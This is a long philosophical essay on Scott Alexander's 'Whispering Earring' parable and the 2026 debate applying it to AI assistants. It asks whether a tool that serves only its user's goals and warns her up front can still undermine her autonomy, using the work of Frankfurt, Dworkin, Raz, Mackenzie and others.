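# Can a tool that pursues only its user's goals, and warns of its costs, still undermine autonomy?

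## What is the puzzle about a faithful tool that warns its user?

Autonomy, in moral and political philosophy, means governing one's life by one's own values and judgement. The word covers a person's ability to do this, her actually doing it, and her right to make the decisions that are hers. A patient who hears out her surgeon and declines the operation exercises her autonomy, even if the surgeon thinks her foolish. When people lose autonomy, it is often because someone else wants something from them. A swindler may lie to them to get their savings, or a government may threaten them to make them obey.

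Suppose a tool has no purposes apart from its user's, knows better than she does what will make her happy, and begins by advising her not to use it. She uses it anyway, and over the years she loses the ability to run her own life. It is hard to say who has wronged her, or whether anything has gone wrong. Scott Alexander (2012) told the story of such a tool in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a post on his personal blog. Readers know the story as "The Whispering Earring" and still disagree about it.

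### The earring and its wearers

The earring is a small topaz tetrahedron on a gold wire, and it talks to whoever puts it on. Its first words are always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores them, it never repeats the suggestion. From then on, it offers advice in the same form whenever she has a decision to make, and the advice is always right.

Alexander calls the earring's advice "right" in the sense that it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of by herself. It is not always the best advice possible, and it will not necessarily put her on a throne or help her end the world's miseries. The earring aims at her happiness. It tells her how to succeed at work if that would make her happiest, but tells her to do the job badly and go home to bed if she would be happier doing that. Alexander expressly denies that it works toward a "foreign goal", meaning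 one that belongs to the tool, its maker or a third party rather than the user.

At first the earring speaks up only about large decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and recommends a breakfast that turns out to be exactly what she wanted, though she hadn't known it. Later it switches to rapid hisses and clicks, each corresponding to a single movement, such as contracting the biceps by about a third or pronouncing the letter p. The wearer finds this disconcerting at first, then comes to understand it, and eventually stops noticing it as her muscles respond to the clicks by reflex. The earring's behaviour doesn't change after that, and she goes on to live an unusually successful life, generally ending up wealthy and well loved, with a big, contented family.

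A chronicle in the story gives the histories of 274 wearers. It records nobody who regretted following the earring's advice and nobody who disobeyed it without regret. Read literally, this implies that everyone who kept the earring on should have regretted it, because the earring's first advice was to take it off. Perhaps the chroniclers did not count that advice. But the earring is always right, so it was also right when it recommended its own removal. The wearer would have been better off without it, however good her life with it was, and Alexander never explains how.

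Alexander does supply a clue. A sage named Kadmi Rachumion visits the city that owns the earring and investigates its history. He confirms from the records and from every living wearer that the first whisper never varies. The priests who prepare the dead for burial eventually admit to him that wearers' brains are deformed. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of our reasoning and planning, has wasted away, while the lower regions that handle reflexes have grown far beyond their normal size. The sage then puts the earring on and questions it for two hours in three languages, but Alexander leaves out its answers. He takes it off and recommends that the city lock it in the deepest part of its treasure vaults, which the city does. This raises a separate question about who may keep such a thing from people who want it. A commentator adds that people are lucky to be foolish,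 since otherwise they would have no use for the little freedom they have, and cites a rule against ever taking the shortest path between two points.

### What the author said about it

Readers began to argue within hours, and Alexander answered some of them. The first suggested that the earring turns its wearer into a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing. Alexander replied that he could not rule this out but did not expect it, so the loss he had in mind was apparently something other than consciousness. Another reader saw no loss, arguing that somebody is living an enviable life and that it hardly matters if that somebody is an earring and half a brain. Alexander asked whether this reader would willingly swallow a parasitic worm that would eat the reader's brain, adopt its goals, connect itself to the nerves and then lead roughly the same life,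 only better.

The worm is a useful comparison to the earring because it too pursues only the goals its host already had. Anyone who would refuse the worm must therefore object to something other than its goals, and that objection may or may not apply to an earring that only talks.

A few days later, Alexander seems to have given the story a different emphasis. In *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)* (2025), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, one participant quoted a passage in which he said the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", and not a warning against technology that isn't truly part of its user. The accompanying link is to a copy of his blog that the Internet Archive saved on 7 October 2012, four days after the story appeared. A second participant recalled objecting at the time that ordinary people get such power only through technology,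 so a parable about the power is almost bound to be about technology too.

On this account, the earring counts as part of the wearer, and her trouble is that she has become so good at getting what she wants that she has nothing left to work out. This fits the rule about the shortest path better than it fits the rest of the story. The earring has a native language and can converse with a stranger, and the parasitic worm is a very clear image of replacement by something else. Alexander's own remarks support both readings, so readers will have to judge from the facts of the case whether the wearer has lost her autonomy.

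### The exchange of 2026

In 2026 a writer using the name Dentosal published a post that treated the earring as a parable about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Dentosal described the temptation to hand one's executive function (the ability to plan and to get started) to Claude or a future assistant. A commenter called uugr added that the earring might be right about what would make its wearer happy, but it is not the wearer, and the more the wearer relies on it, the less room remains for the untidy person they used to be.

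*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* (2026) replies to both of them. Its author believes that readers bring the horror to the story themselves. He points out that nothing in Alexander's text shows a gentle person turning into a monster or a poet into a dentist; the wearers prosper as themselves and dither less. He takes stimulants for attention deficit disorder and fully identifies with the person he is on them, and he thinks the earring likewise reduces friction without changing a person's goals. He is not alarmed that wearers hand over their muscle movements, because nobody consciously works out the contractions needed to pronounce a word. If the neocortex has withered and the wearer still leads a coherent life, he argues, then the earring must be doing the neocortex's work, and on some theories of personal identity the wearer has survived inside it. He adds that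 a malicious device clever enough to run a life flawlessly could have lied in its first whisper. The earring instead discloses the danger and then serves faithfully, which strikes him as closer to informed consent than to predation. He closes by describing the earring as a device that "never optimizes a foreign goal, warns you up front about the metaphysical price" and then moves the wearer's mind to a better home.

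He concedes that the consent is far from perfect by modern medical standards. He also concedes that Dentosal may well be right about Claude, since present language models are neither perfectly competent nor guaranteed to be honest, and nobody knows whether they would preserve a user's values if she delegated heavily to them. But his claim concerns a tool with the earring's actual properties. His essay is a good place to begin because he sets aside complaints about bad advice and hidden motives, which leaves only the question of whether a faithful tool can do this kind of harm.

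### The defence as an argument

The essay is mainly about personal identity, and its author does not set out a formal argument about autonomy. One can be assembled from what he writes, though, and it is an attractive one:

1. The tool serves only the user's own goals.
2. Before she began, it told her that she would do better without it.
3. She may stop using it at any time.
4. Therefore her autonomy is intact.

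Each premise answers a familiar worry. The claim that the tool pursues only her goals answers the suspicion that somebody is using her. It also seems to clear the tool of manipulation, which is roughly influence that works neither by force nor by giving a person good reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A salesman who invents a rival buyer to hurry a hesitant customer manipulates her. The earring invents nothing, but it tells its wearer what would be better without giving reasons.

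One of Alexander's first readers complicated the claim that the earring pursues its wearer's goals by asking what it would do for someone who wants to think for herself. A person who wants to solve a Sudoku usually wants to solve it herself, so a whispered answer spoils it. The earring can respect that goal by keeping quiet, or it can give her the answer and serve only part of what she wanted. The same reader suggested that the first whisper might be a warning that the earring helps with the lesser aims through which people pursue their real ones.

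The premise about the warning appeals to informed consent, which is voluntary authorisation by a competent person who understands what she is authorising. A patient gives it when she agrees to an operation after her doctor has explained the risks and alternatives. If she signs a form in a language she cannot read, she has not given informed consent. The earring's eight-word warning contains a recommendation but no explanation. *Contra The Usual Interpretation* credits the warning with disclosing a downside, but the warning does not mention the wearer's brain, and the sage had to press the priests to learn what happens to it.

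The story gives the least support for the wearer's freedom to stop. The essayist imagines the earring announcing its terms and adding that the wearer may leave now, but that covers only the moment of the warning. To protect her autonomy over a lifetime, she must remain free to take the earring off and still be able to do so after twenty years. Alexander doesn't suggest that the earring resists removal, but he also describes no long-term wearer who took it off.

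Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only with the further assumption that a tool meeting these conditions cannot undermine autonomy in any other way. The premises describe the tool's aims and the terms on which she uses it. But autonomy, as defined above, also includes an ability of hers, and none of the premises is about what happens to that ability. A defender can reply that the ability matters only as a means to getting the life she wants, which she now has. Much of the disagreement is about whether that reply succeeds.

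If the argument succeeds, it is awkward for the sage, who recommended withholding from other people a tool that served them and had warned them. This looks like paternalism, which means interfering with a person, or substituting one's judgement for hers, for her own good and without her consent. A man who hides his grandmother's cigarettes to protect her lungs acts paternalistically. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. Which kind the sage practised depends on how much the wearers understood, so how we judge him depends partly on how we judge the warning.

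### Advice she weighs and movements she does not

"Using the earring" covers two different conditions, and an answer that fits one may not fit the other. In the early stage, the wearer hears a sentence, considers it, and decides whether to act on it, like someone with a very good friend. In the late stage, the clicks produce her movements directly and she considers nothing. The change comes when obeying becomes a reflex, which happens some time after the earring switches from sentences to muscle instructions, because at first she hears and understands those instructions. It has little to do with the size of the decision, since she can weigh a suggestion about breakfast as easily as one about a career.

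The early stage can look like augmentation, in which a person uses a tool to extend what she can do while staying in charge of doing it. A walker who consults a map and then chooses her own way across a city augments her sense of direction. If she follows spoken directions without looking up, the device navigates for her and her own ability goes unused, which is substitution. One of the 2012 commenters applied this distinction to the earring. She wrote that she would consider wearing it as a learning aid if she would learn faster with it than without it, but that if it limited judgement that would otherwise have grown, its advice to take it off made sense.

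The essayist tries to close the gap between the stages by pointing to speech. People already delegate their muscle movements to parts of the nervous system they know nothing about, and another reader observed in 2012 that he could never catch a ball by conscious thought alone. These examples do show that a movement can be a person's own without her attending to it. But a speaker who pays no attention to her lips has usually decided what to say. In the late stage, the earring supplies both the movement and the plan it belongs to, and the wearer contributes at most the wish that the plan is meant to satisfy.

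Some cases are harder to classify. One reader complained that the ruined brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a subtler device, a pair of glasses that change how things seem according to their consequences. Through them a dishonest trader looks like a huckster, a bad career move is heard in an annoying voice, and salad tastes wonderful. The user sets their strength with a knob that runs from zero, which is ordinary perception, to one. At 0.1, the glasses only blunt the tricks she is most vulnerable to. She never receives an instruction and makes every decision herself, so if the test is whether she considers what she does, she stays in the early stage permanently. Yet the glasses determine how her options look before she considers them, and the reader expected that she would come to depend on them just as a wearer depends on the earring.

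A defender of the earring could also try to stay in the early stage on purpose. A reader posting as gjm11 proposed wearing it for only a day or two each week, and taking it off at once for a month if it ever recommended something with no plausible rationale. He wondered whether the earring would still begin by advising such a wearer to remove it, and said he would remove it if it did. In the story, Alexander shows only the sage taking the earring off, after two hours.

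## Does serving only the user's goals protect her autonomy?

The defence assumes that the tool serves only the user's own goals. Even if it does, most philosophers who have studied autonomy think self-government requires more than getting what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2003) sorts the usual requirements into two groups. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires and values are really her own, and competency conditions concern her abilities, such as reasoning and self-control. A tool with no foreign goals helps with authenticity because it doesn't plant anyone else's purposes in her, but it doesn't guarantee competency. An unconscious patient, for example, isn't running her own life even if good nurses faithfully serve her wishes for months.

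### Endorsing one's own desires

Discussions of authenticity still usually start from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He observed that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt called the craving a first-order desire and the wish to be rid of it a second-order desire. Someone who wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act has what he called a second-order volition. She has the will she wants when the desires that actually move her are the ones she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, writers on autonomy adopted his account as a model of self-government.

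Frankfurt explained this with three drug addicts. An unwilling addict hates his craving but gives in to it anyway, while a willing addict is glad to have it. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

In the early stage the wearer passes Frankfurt's test easily. She hears that she would do better to have bread for breakfast, finds that she wants it, and is content to be a person who acts on such advice. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), point out that someone who follows another's advice still acts on her own judgement that she should follow it. The 2026 essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation* appeals to this kind of endorsement when its author compares the earring to his stimulants, whose effects he endorses even when he is off them. He can compare the two conditions because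 his medication wears off, but a long-term wearer never gets to make that comparison.

Frankfurt's view is harder to apply to the late stage. The wearer may still want the clicks to move her, which would make her like the willing addict. T. M. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's articles, explains that this addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, yet lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. The earring ensures that what moves the wearer matches what she wants to move her, so the match is not a coincidence, but she does not bring it about herself.

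Or she may no longer have any attitude to her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, extends the idea of the wanton to people with dementia who cannot take a higher-order attitude to what they want, and a wearer whose neocortex has wasted away may also be a wanton in this sense. A defender can answer that the earring now holds those attitudes for her. But this preserves her autonomy only if the earring has become part of her, and that does not follow from the premise that it pursues only her goals.

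Frankfurt later gave more weight to what he called satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" toward one's motives. A contented wearer fits this description, but so does a sleeping person. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt required satisfaction to come from a person's own appreciation of her condition, so a wearer who has stopped noticing the clicks doesn't meet his requirement.

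Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self* (2025), raise a similar difficulty about AI assistants. They ask whether a user can fully own a plan that an assistant predicted accurately, and perhaps carried out for her, and whether she will accept the blame if it goes wrong. An accurate prediction doesn't settle the matter, because a husband who orders exactly what his wife would have chosen has still placed the order himself.

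### How she came to have them

A well-known problem with endorsement is that it can itself be the result of manipulation. A brainwashed woman can approve wholeheartedly of what her captors taught her to want, and testing her approval against a higher desire doesn't help, because that desire may have been manipulated too. Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two ways to stop this regress. Frankfurt looks to the structure of a person's attitudes, while Gerald Dworkin and Christman look to how she came to have them.

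Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that the process of identifying must meet certain conditions. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his test, which excludes influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis is the obvious example. In the early stage, the earring advises the wearer openly, in sentences, and she can check its advice against her own experience, such as how breakfast tasted, so she seems to pass. But Vice argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy, so the wearer may lack it even if she passes.

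Dworkin eventually stopped requiring that a person identify with her desires. He required instead, among other things, the capacity to ask whether she does. People with ordinary habits have this capacity. A man who takes the same route to work every day can stop and ask himself whether he likes it. Even acting on a whim needn't be a failure of self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss argues that a spontaneous act may express what someone cares about better than a considered one. But the late-stage wearer has presumably lost the ability to stop and ask whether she identifies with her desires.

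Christman's own theory, which he set out in 1991, looks at the history of each desire. A desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, and if nothing disabled her powers of reflection during that process. A taste for bread she picked up from the earring in her first month would probably pass, because she watched the advice succeed and could have objected. A desire she acquired after her neocortex had withered would fail, because she could no longer reflect on it. This would be so even if the earring acted only for her good in both cases.

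### Reasons, skills and options

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) presents a theory of moral responsibility, but Buss and Westlund list it among the theories of autonomy that require a person to respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza examine the mechanism, or process, that actually leads to her conduct, such as deliberation or habit. This mechanism must enable her to recognise an intelligible range of reasons and to act on them, and it must be her own.

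The earring recognises reasons better than anyone. If the wearer's house caught fire, the clicks would change and she would leave before she smelled smoke. The late stage is therefore highly responsive to reasons, and the verdict depends on whether the mechanism is her own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She sees that her choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases these views on the evidence. People can do this for habits, so perhaps a wearer could take responsibility for the clicks as a driver does for braking at red lights. But the driver brakes because of something he learned, and he knows what a red light means. The late-stage wearer makes the movements without knowing the earring's reasons for them.

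Diana Meyers, in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), treated autonomy as a set of skills that people use in combination to discover what they are like, decide what they want to become, and direct their lives accordingly. These include introspection, imagination and the resolve to carry out a decision. A tool might well support these skills. Christman (2025), in his notes to the encyclopedia entry, mentions Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs "scaffolding", which can include technology as well as other people. On Meyers's view, the early-stage wearer remains autonomous as long as she keeps using these skills, but the late-stage wearer is no longer autonomous because she has lost them.

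The defender would answer Meyers that skills are only a means to the life one wants. This is plausible for finding the cheapest flight, but less so for introspection and imagination, which people use partly to decide what they want. Someone undecided between having children and staying free to travel may not yet have a settled preference for a tool to detect. If the earring decides for her, it does more than help her pursue a goal she already had.

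Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), named three conditions for an autonomous life. A person needs the mental abilities to form complex intentions and plan how to carry them out, and she needs an adequate range of options. She also needs independence, which for Raz means freedom from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the second condition with two people who lack adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can choose only trivial things, such as when to eat and when to sleep. A woman on an island with a fierce animal can think only of escaping it, so every choice she makes is about survival.

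The earring's wearers are in neither position. They grow rich, which if anything widens their options, and nobody threatens them. Schiller and colleagues worry that the better an assistant becomes at removing uncertainty, the less able its user will be to see many possibilities as open. That doesn't seem to show that the user has fewer options, since a traveller who knows which train is fastest can still take the slow one. On Raz's account, the problem in the late stage is the wearer's mental abilities. If she cannot plan, she isn't the author of her life, whatever her options are and however faithfully something else plans for her.

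### Living under another's direction

Relational theories hold that autonomy depends partly on how a person stands toward others. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana denied that a man who freely chooses to become a slave, and is content, is autonomous, because other people now control how he lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that such a view reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. On such a view, a nun who takes a vow of obedience would lose her autonomy, however carefully she made that choice.

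In the early stage the earring only advises, so Oshana has little reason to object. After some years, though, it has practical control of the wearer's life. Oshana would object to that control even though the earring, unlike a slave owner, won't order anything the wearer hates.

Catriona Mackenzie (2014) divided autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination concerns a person's freedoms and opportunities, self-governance concerns her competence and authenticity, and self-authorisation concerns her sense that she is entitled to run her own life and answer for it. Self-authorisation includes trusting her own judgement, and the earring may damage that trust even while it still speaks in sentences. The wearer regrets it every time she disobeys, so after a few months she will have learned that her judgement is worse than the earring's about everything from her career to when she goes to bed.

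The earring's record gives its wearer no reason to limit her self-distrust to particular skills, so she may come to defer to it about what is worth wanting. A defender can say that she has merely learned the truth, and that people who discover they can't sing lose some confidence without losing their autonomy. But those people can still trust themselves to decide whether music matters to them. Mackenzie's theory is the most likely to imply a problem with the wearer's autonomy early on, though how serious a problem would depend on the wearer.

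The verdicts below assume that the earring has not become part of its wearer.

| Account | Early stage | Late stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Doubtful | She endorses taking the advice, but may later have no attitude to her motives |
| Dworkin and Christman | Autonomous | Not autonomous | She can question how the earring affects her at first, and later cannot |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Autonomous | Probably not autonomous | The earring responds to the reasons, and its workings are probably not hers |
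| Meyers | Autonomous while she uses her skills | Not autonomous | She has lost the skills |
| Raz | Autonomous | Not autonomous | She can no longer form and carry out plans |
| Oshana | Autonomous | Not autonomous | The earring has practical control of her life |
| Mackenzie | At risk | Not autonomous | She loses trust in her judgement, then the judgement itself |

None of the late-stage failures involves a goal that isn't the wearer's own. So even if the tool serves only her goals, her autonomy can still fail on most of these accounts.

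### Is happiness her goal?

There is also reason to doubt that the earring pursues only its wearer's goals. In Scott Alexander's story, it tells the wearer what will make her happiest, but by the time it directs her muscles it is working toward "whatever your goals at that moment may be". *Contra The Usual Interpretation* suggests that it may instead serve her "considered interests". What makes her happiest can differ from her goals at that moment, and either can differ from her considered interests.

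Imagine a woman whose brother disappeared in a war. Her present desire is to sleep rather than go through another box of records tonight. Learning what happened to him is one of her considered values, because on reflection she would say it matters more to her than almost anything. Yet she would be happiest, meaning she would feel best over the rest of her life, if she gave up and never found out. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Hedonists identify it with happiness, and others with getting what one wants or with a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. John Stuart Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counted autonomy itself as "one of the elements of well-being".

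An earring that aims at happiness would tell her to drop the search. She would be happier if she did, and no maker or third party would gain from it. But although she wants to be happy, the earring ranks happiness above everything else, which she never decided to do.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She could choose her experiences in advance, and once inside she would believe they were real. Nozick expected his readers to refuse. He argued that people want to do certain things, not merely to feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone floating in a tank is hardly any sort of person. If someone refuses for reasons like these, a tool that recommended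 the tank because she would be happiest there would be pursuing an aim she rejects.

Critics doubt how much people's refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine prove. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, then asked whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, they divided roughly evenly, so people who refuse to enter may do so partly because they prefer the life they already know. But Nozick was arguing that more matters to people than how their lives feel from the inside. The claim that happiness can be a foreign goal is much weaker and requires only that some people put truth or achievement ahead of how they feel, as some plainly do.

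The earring differs from the experience machine because its wearers' families and fortunes are real. Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever results its user wanted. This machine is much closer to the earring, and the complaint about illusion doesn't apply to it. Nozick was still disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

Some people may sincerely put happiness first. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes an approach on which any values are compatible with autonomy as long as a person accepts them on her own. On this approach, the earring imposes nothing on someone who accepts that ranking on her own. The defender could also stretch "happiest" to cover everything a wearer cares about, so that a happy life for the sister includes the truth about her brother. Then even in her case the earring pursues no goal that isn't hers, but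 it must also give weight to what she wants to do for herself.

### Goals that include doing the thing oneself

A crossword fan, like the Sudoku player, doesn't look at the solutions printed in the newspaper, because her goal includes both an outcome and a way of reaching it. The reader who brought up Sudoku in 2012 also gave the more serious example of someone who wants to be a famous and successful scientist and understands success as real mastery of the subject. The earring could make her famous by dictating her papers, but she wouldn't have mastered the subject.

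Another reader said in 2012 that he could play better chess by asking a program for his moves, but that this would be boring, cheating, or both. When *Contra The Usual Interpretation* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter made a similar point about the champion Magnus Carlsen and Stockfish, a program far stronger than he is. Carlsen would win more often if he copied its moves, but he would be doing less of what a chess player does.

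The essay's author replied that people who enjoy chess should play it, and those who only want to win should use the chess engine Stockfish. He doesn't much care about planning under uncertainty or struggling to be happy for their own sake. He has depression and wants it treated, just as he would want a surgeon to remove a melanoma. In the essay, he suggests that effort and self-direction may be "messy instruments" that humans evolved because they had no perfect advice.

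His examples suit his case because they involve goals where only the result matters. Nobody wants to cure a melanoma unaided, and a person with depression loses nothing by recovering with help. But a man who wants to make up with his sister wants to be the one who apologises. If the earring chooses his words and controls how his mouth forms each sound, it is unclear whether he has apologised, even if his sister hears a perfect apology. Much of friendship, bringing up children and deciding what to believe is similar.

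People differ in how much of their lives is like the melanoma and how much is like the crossword, as the comments on the essay show. One commenter was very tempted to wear the earring for real-world tasks, but not at all for his favourite video game. Another, who also has attention deficit disorder and depression, would wear it until he had reached modest financial security, then take it off and start living his own life. He evidently saw earning money as an obstacle, and living afterwards as something he wanted to do himself.

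### Would a perfect tool hold back?

The defender can reasonably reply that if the earring really serves the wearer's goals, and she wants to solve the crossword herself, it will let her. It could still give advice, as a good teacher tells a student which problem to try next without showing him the solution. For example, it could advise the scientist to struggle with a proof for another week. The reader who thought of the scientist was not sure there would be a problem if the earring's advice left the scientist with the mental exercise he wanted. So the crossword example is an objection only to tools that misunderstand what their users want.

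This seems right about a perfect tool, but the earring doesn't behave like one. It advises on every decision and ends up directing the wearer's muscles. Surely some of the 274 recorded wearers liked puzzles or wanted to raise their children in their own way, but Alexander mentions no one to whom the earring gave only hints.

The earring's first piece of advice, that its wearer take it off, may explain why. A tutor can help someone master a science, but an adviser that speaks at every decision and is always right is of very little use to someone who wants to work out for herself how to live. Once she has heard the answer, she can no longer reach it unaided. Such an adviser can serve that goal only by recommending its own removal. After that, the earring serves the goals it can serve while she wears it, which leaves out some of the goals she had when she put it on.

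*Contra The Usual Interpretation* explains the first whisper differently. It suggests that many users believe a person cannot survive the replacement of her brain, and that the earring warns them in case they would object. The essayist suspects that it might not warn someone like him at all. In the story, however, the sage finds that the warning never varies, though at least a few of so many wearers would presumably share the essayist's relaxed view of brain replacement.

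A defender could still say that a wearer who ignores the earring's warning has shown that she cares more about results than about deciding for herself, and that the earring respects this. That may be true of some wearers. But one choice on the first day is weak evidence of what someone wants for her whole life. She might also want help with money but not with her friendships, and the earring doesn't let her accept one without the other.

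Some people may have no goals that include their own effort. The earring serves everything these people want, and the first premise is true for them. But they would still end up unable to question a desire or plan a day, so Dworkin, Meyers and Raz would have to deny that such people govern themselves.

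## Is the user free if she can always ignore the advice?

The defence also depends on the wearer's freedom to refuse. The earring can only whisper advice, and a wearer who dislikes the advice can have eggs when it suggests bread, or take the earring off. People often ignore their doctors and mothers, and nobody thinks that doctors and mothers control their lives.

A user who is free to ignore advice may still gradually come to follow it without weighing it. Another person may also have power over her even while he doesn't interfere with her. Whether her freedom to refuse protects her depends on how she comes to use the advice and what she could still do without it.

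### When advice becomes authority

A ship's captain entering an unfamiliar harbour usually takes on a local pilot and steers as he directs. Her goal is still to bring the ship in safely, and she is more likely to achieve it if she does what he says. Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority fits cases like this. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn obedience by serving the people who obey them.

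*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. Under the normal justification thesis, trying to follow the authority's directives must help a person act on the reasons she already has better than she otherwise would. The dependence thesis adds that the authority must base its directives on those same reasons. A ship's pilot, for example, should base his directions on the depth of the channel and the weight of the cargo, not on which berth is nearest his house.

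Raz also held that a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, a claim he called the pre-emption thesis. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains it through Raz's comparison with a court. Each side can argue as it likes until the court rules, but the ruling then replaces those arguments rather than counting as one more.

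Ordinary advice does not replace a person's own judgment. If a friend who knows about wine recommends a bottle, a shopper can weigh his recommendation against the price and what she is cooking. Once she buys whatever he names without looking at the label, she has begun to treat him as an authority, even though his behavior hasn't changed.

The same can happen with the earring, which never gives its wearer an order while it speaks in sentences. In her first month, a wearer who wants eggs hears that bread would be better, remembers that the earring has been right so far, and decides. A year later she hears the same advice and eats bread without considering it. The advice became authority when she stopped weighing it, but its wording stayed the same, so she couldn't tell from the wording that anything had changed. This can happen long before the earring's clicks begin to move her muscles.

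The earring largely satisfies the normal justification thesis, because its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of. But Kirby explains that for Raz, reasons come from everything of value, including other people's interests, whereas the earring aims at the wearer's happiness. If a nurse would be happiest doing her job badly and going home early, the earring will tell her to do that. Her patients will suffer, and she will be acting worse on the reasons she has. The earring still satisfies the thesis in decisions that mostly concern the wearer.

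The earring's first whisper, which advises the wearer to take it off, meets the same standard as its later advice. A wearer who accepts the earring's authority because it is always right has the same reason to take it off as to eat the bread it recommends. Every long-term wearer has therefore come under the earring's authority by disobeying its first whisper. One of the first readers of Scott Alexander's story couldn't see how anyone could accept every command except the first.

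The wearer might reply that the earring has authority because she chose to keep it on. Raz wouldn't have accepted this. According to Kirby, he thought that consent could make the difference for an authority that almost met his conditions, but that in general it couldn't justify one that failed them. Stephen Darwall criticized Raz on other grounds, arguing that authority requires the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, contrast this view with Raz's and defend a more minimal one. A financial planner may know exactly how much her client should save, but a client who buys a boat instead hasn't wronged her. In Darwall's sense, the earring has no authority even over a wearer who always obeys it. This helps the defence somewhat, since she owes the earring nothing, but it doesn't restore her habit of weighing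 advice.

### Matters better decided by oneself

Raz's independence condition limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby explains that people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. So it can matter that a person chooses for herself, even when someone else would choose better. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who has no interest in water toys loses nothing by leaving the question to the board. If deciding on such a rule were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the board might lack authority over her on that question.

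By this test, the earring has a good claim to decide when its wearer goes to bed but a poor claim to decide whether she has children. Yet it phrases its advice on both the same way. A wearer who has stopped weighing its advice about bedtimes may not notice that she should still weigh its advice about children.

Even a wearer who wanted to sort her decisions in this way could find it difficult. Suppose the earring would choose her a somewhat happier marriage than she would choose for herself. She may not know how much happier it would have to be to make up for her not having chosen it. Placani argues that people sometimes can't compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for themselves, and so can't tell whether an authority is legitimate. The earring could presumably tell her, but then it would be deciding which decisions to leave to her.

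A more radical objection is Robert Paul Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts this with Raz's view. Wolff thought an autonomous person may do what someone else tells him, but never simply because he was told to. Raz replied that a person can exercise her autonomy by recognising that someone else is the better judge of a matter. In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz extends this to advice and technical devices, saying that people who follow them keep their self-reliance because "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another".

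This reply defends the earring well as long as the wearer resembles the captain, who has decided to trust her pilot and can decide to stop. Kirby argues that authority preserves self-reliance only if the person under it reliably believes that it meets Raz's conditions and can confirm this through inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Kirby finds passages in Raz both for and against including this requirement in his theory. An early wearer meets the requirement, since she has tried the advice for herself and could read the histories of earlier wearers. A late-stage wearer probably has no beliefs about the earring's legitimacy, and she can't inquire into it.

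The normal justification thesis doesn't apply to her either, because it concerns someone who intends to follow directives, and her muscles respond to the clicks by reflex. At that stage, Raz's theory no longer supports the earring, however good the results are.

A cautious wearer might try to defer less completely. Travis Quigley argues that citizens are likely to do better if they obey the state by habit, but make exceptions when they have good reason, than if they rule out their own reasons for disobeying. A driver with such a habit stops at red lights without thinking, but would drive through one to let an ambulance pass. This seems a sensible way to treat most advisers. The habit is hard to maintain with the earring, because a wearer who regrets every exception will learn to make fewer.

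### Deferring about right and wrong

Suppose a wearer has promised to visit her sick uncle but now wants to go to a wedding on the same day. The earring tells her to visit him, and she does, without knowing why that was the right thing to do. Many philosophers think something is missing when she relies on the earring for this decision, although they would see nothing wrong with her trusting it about train times.

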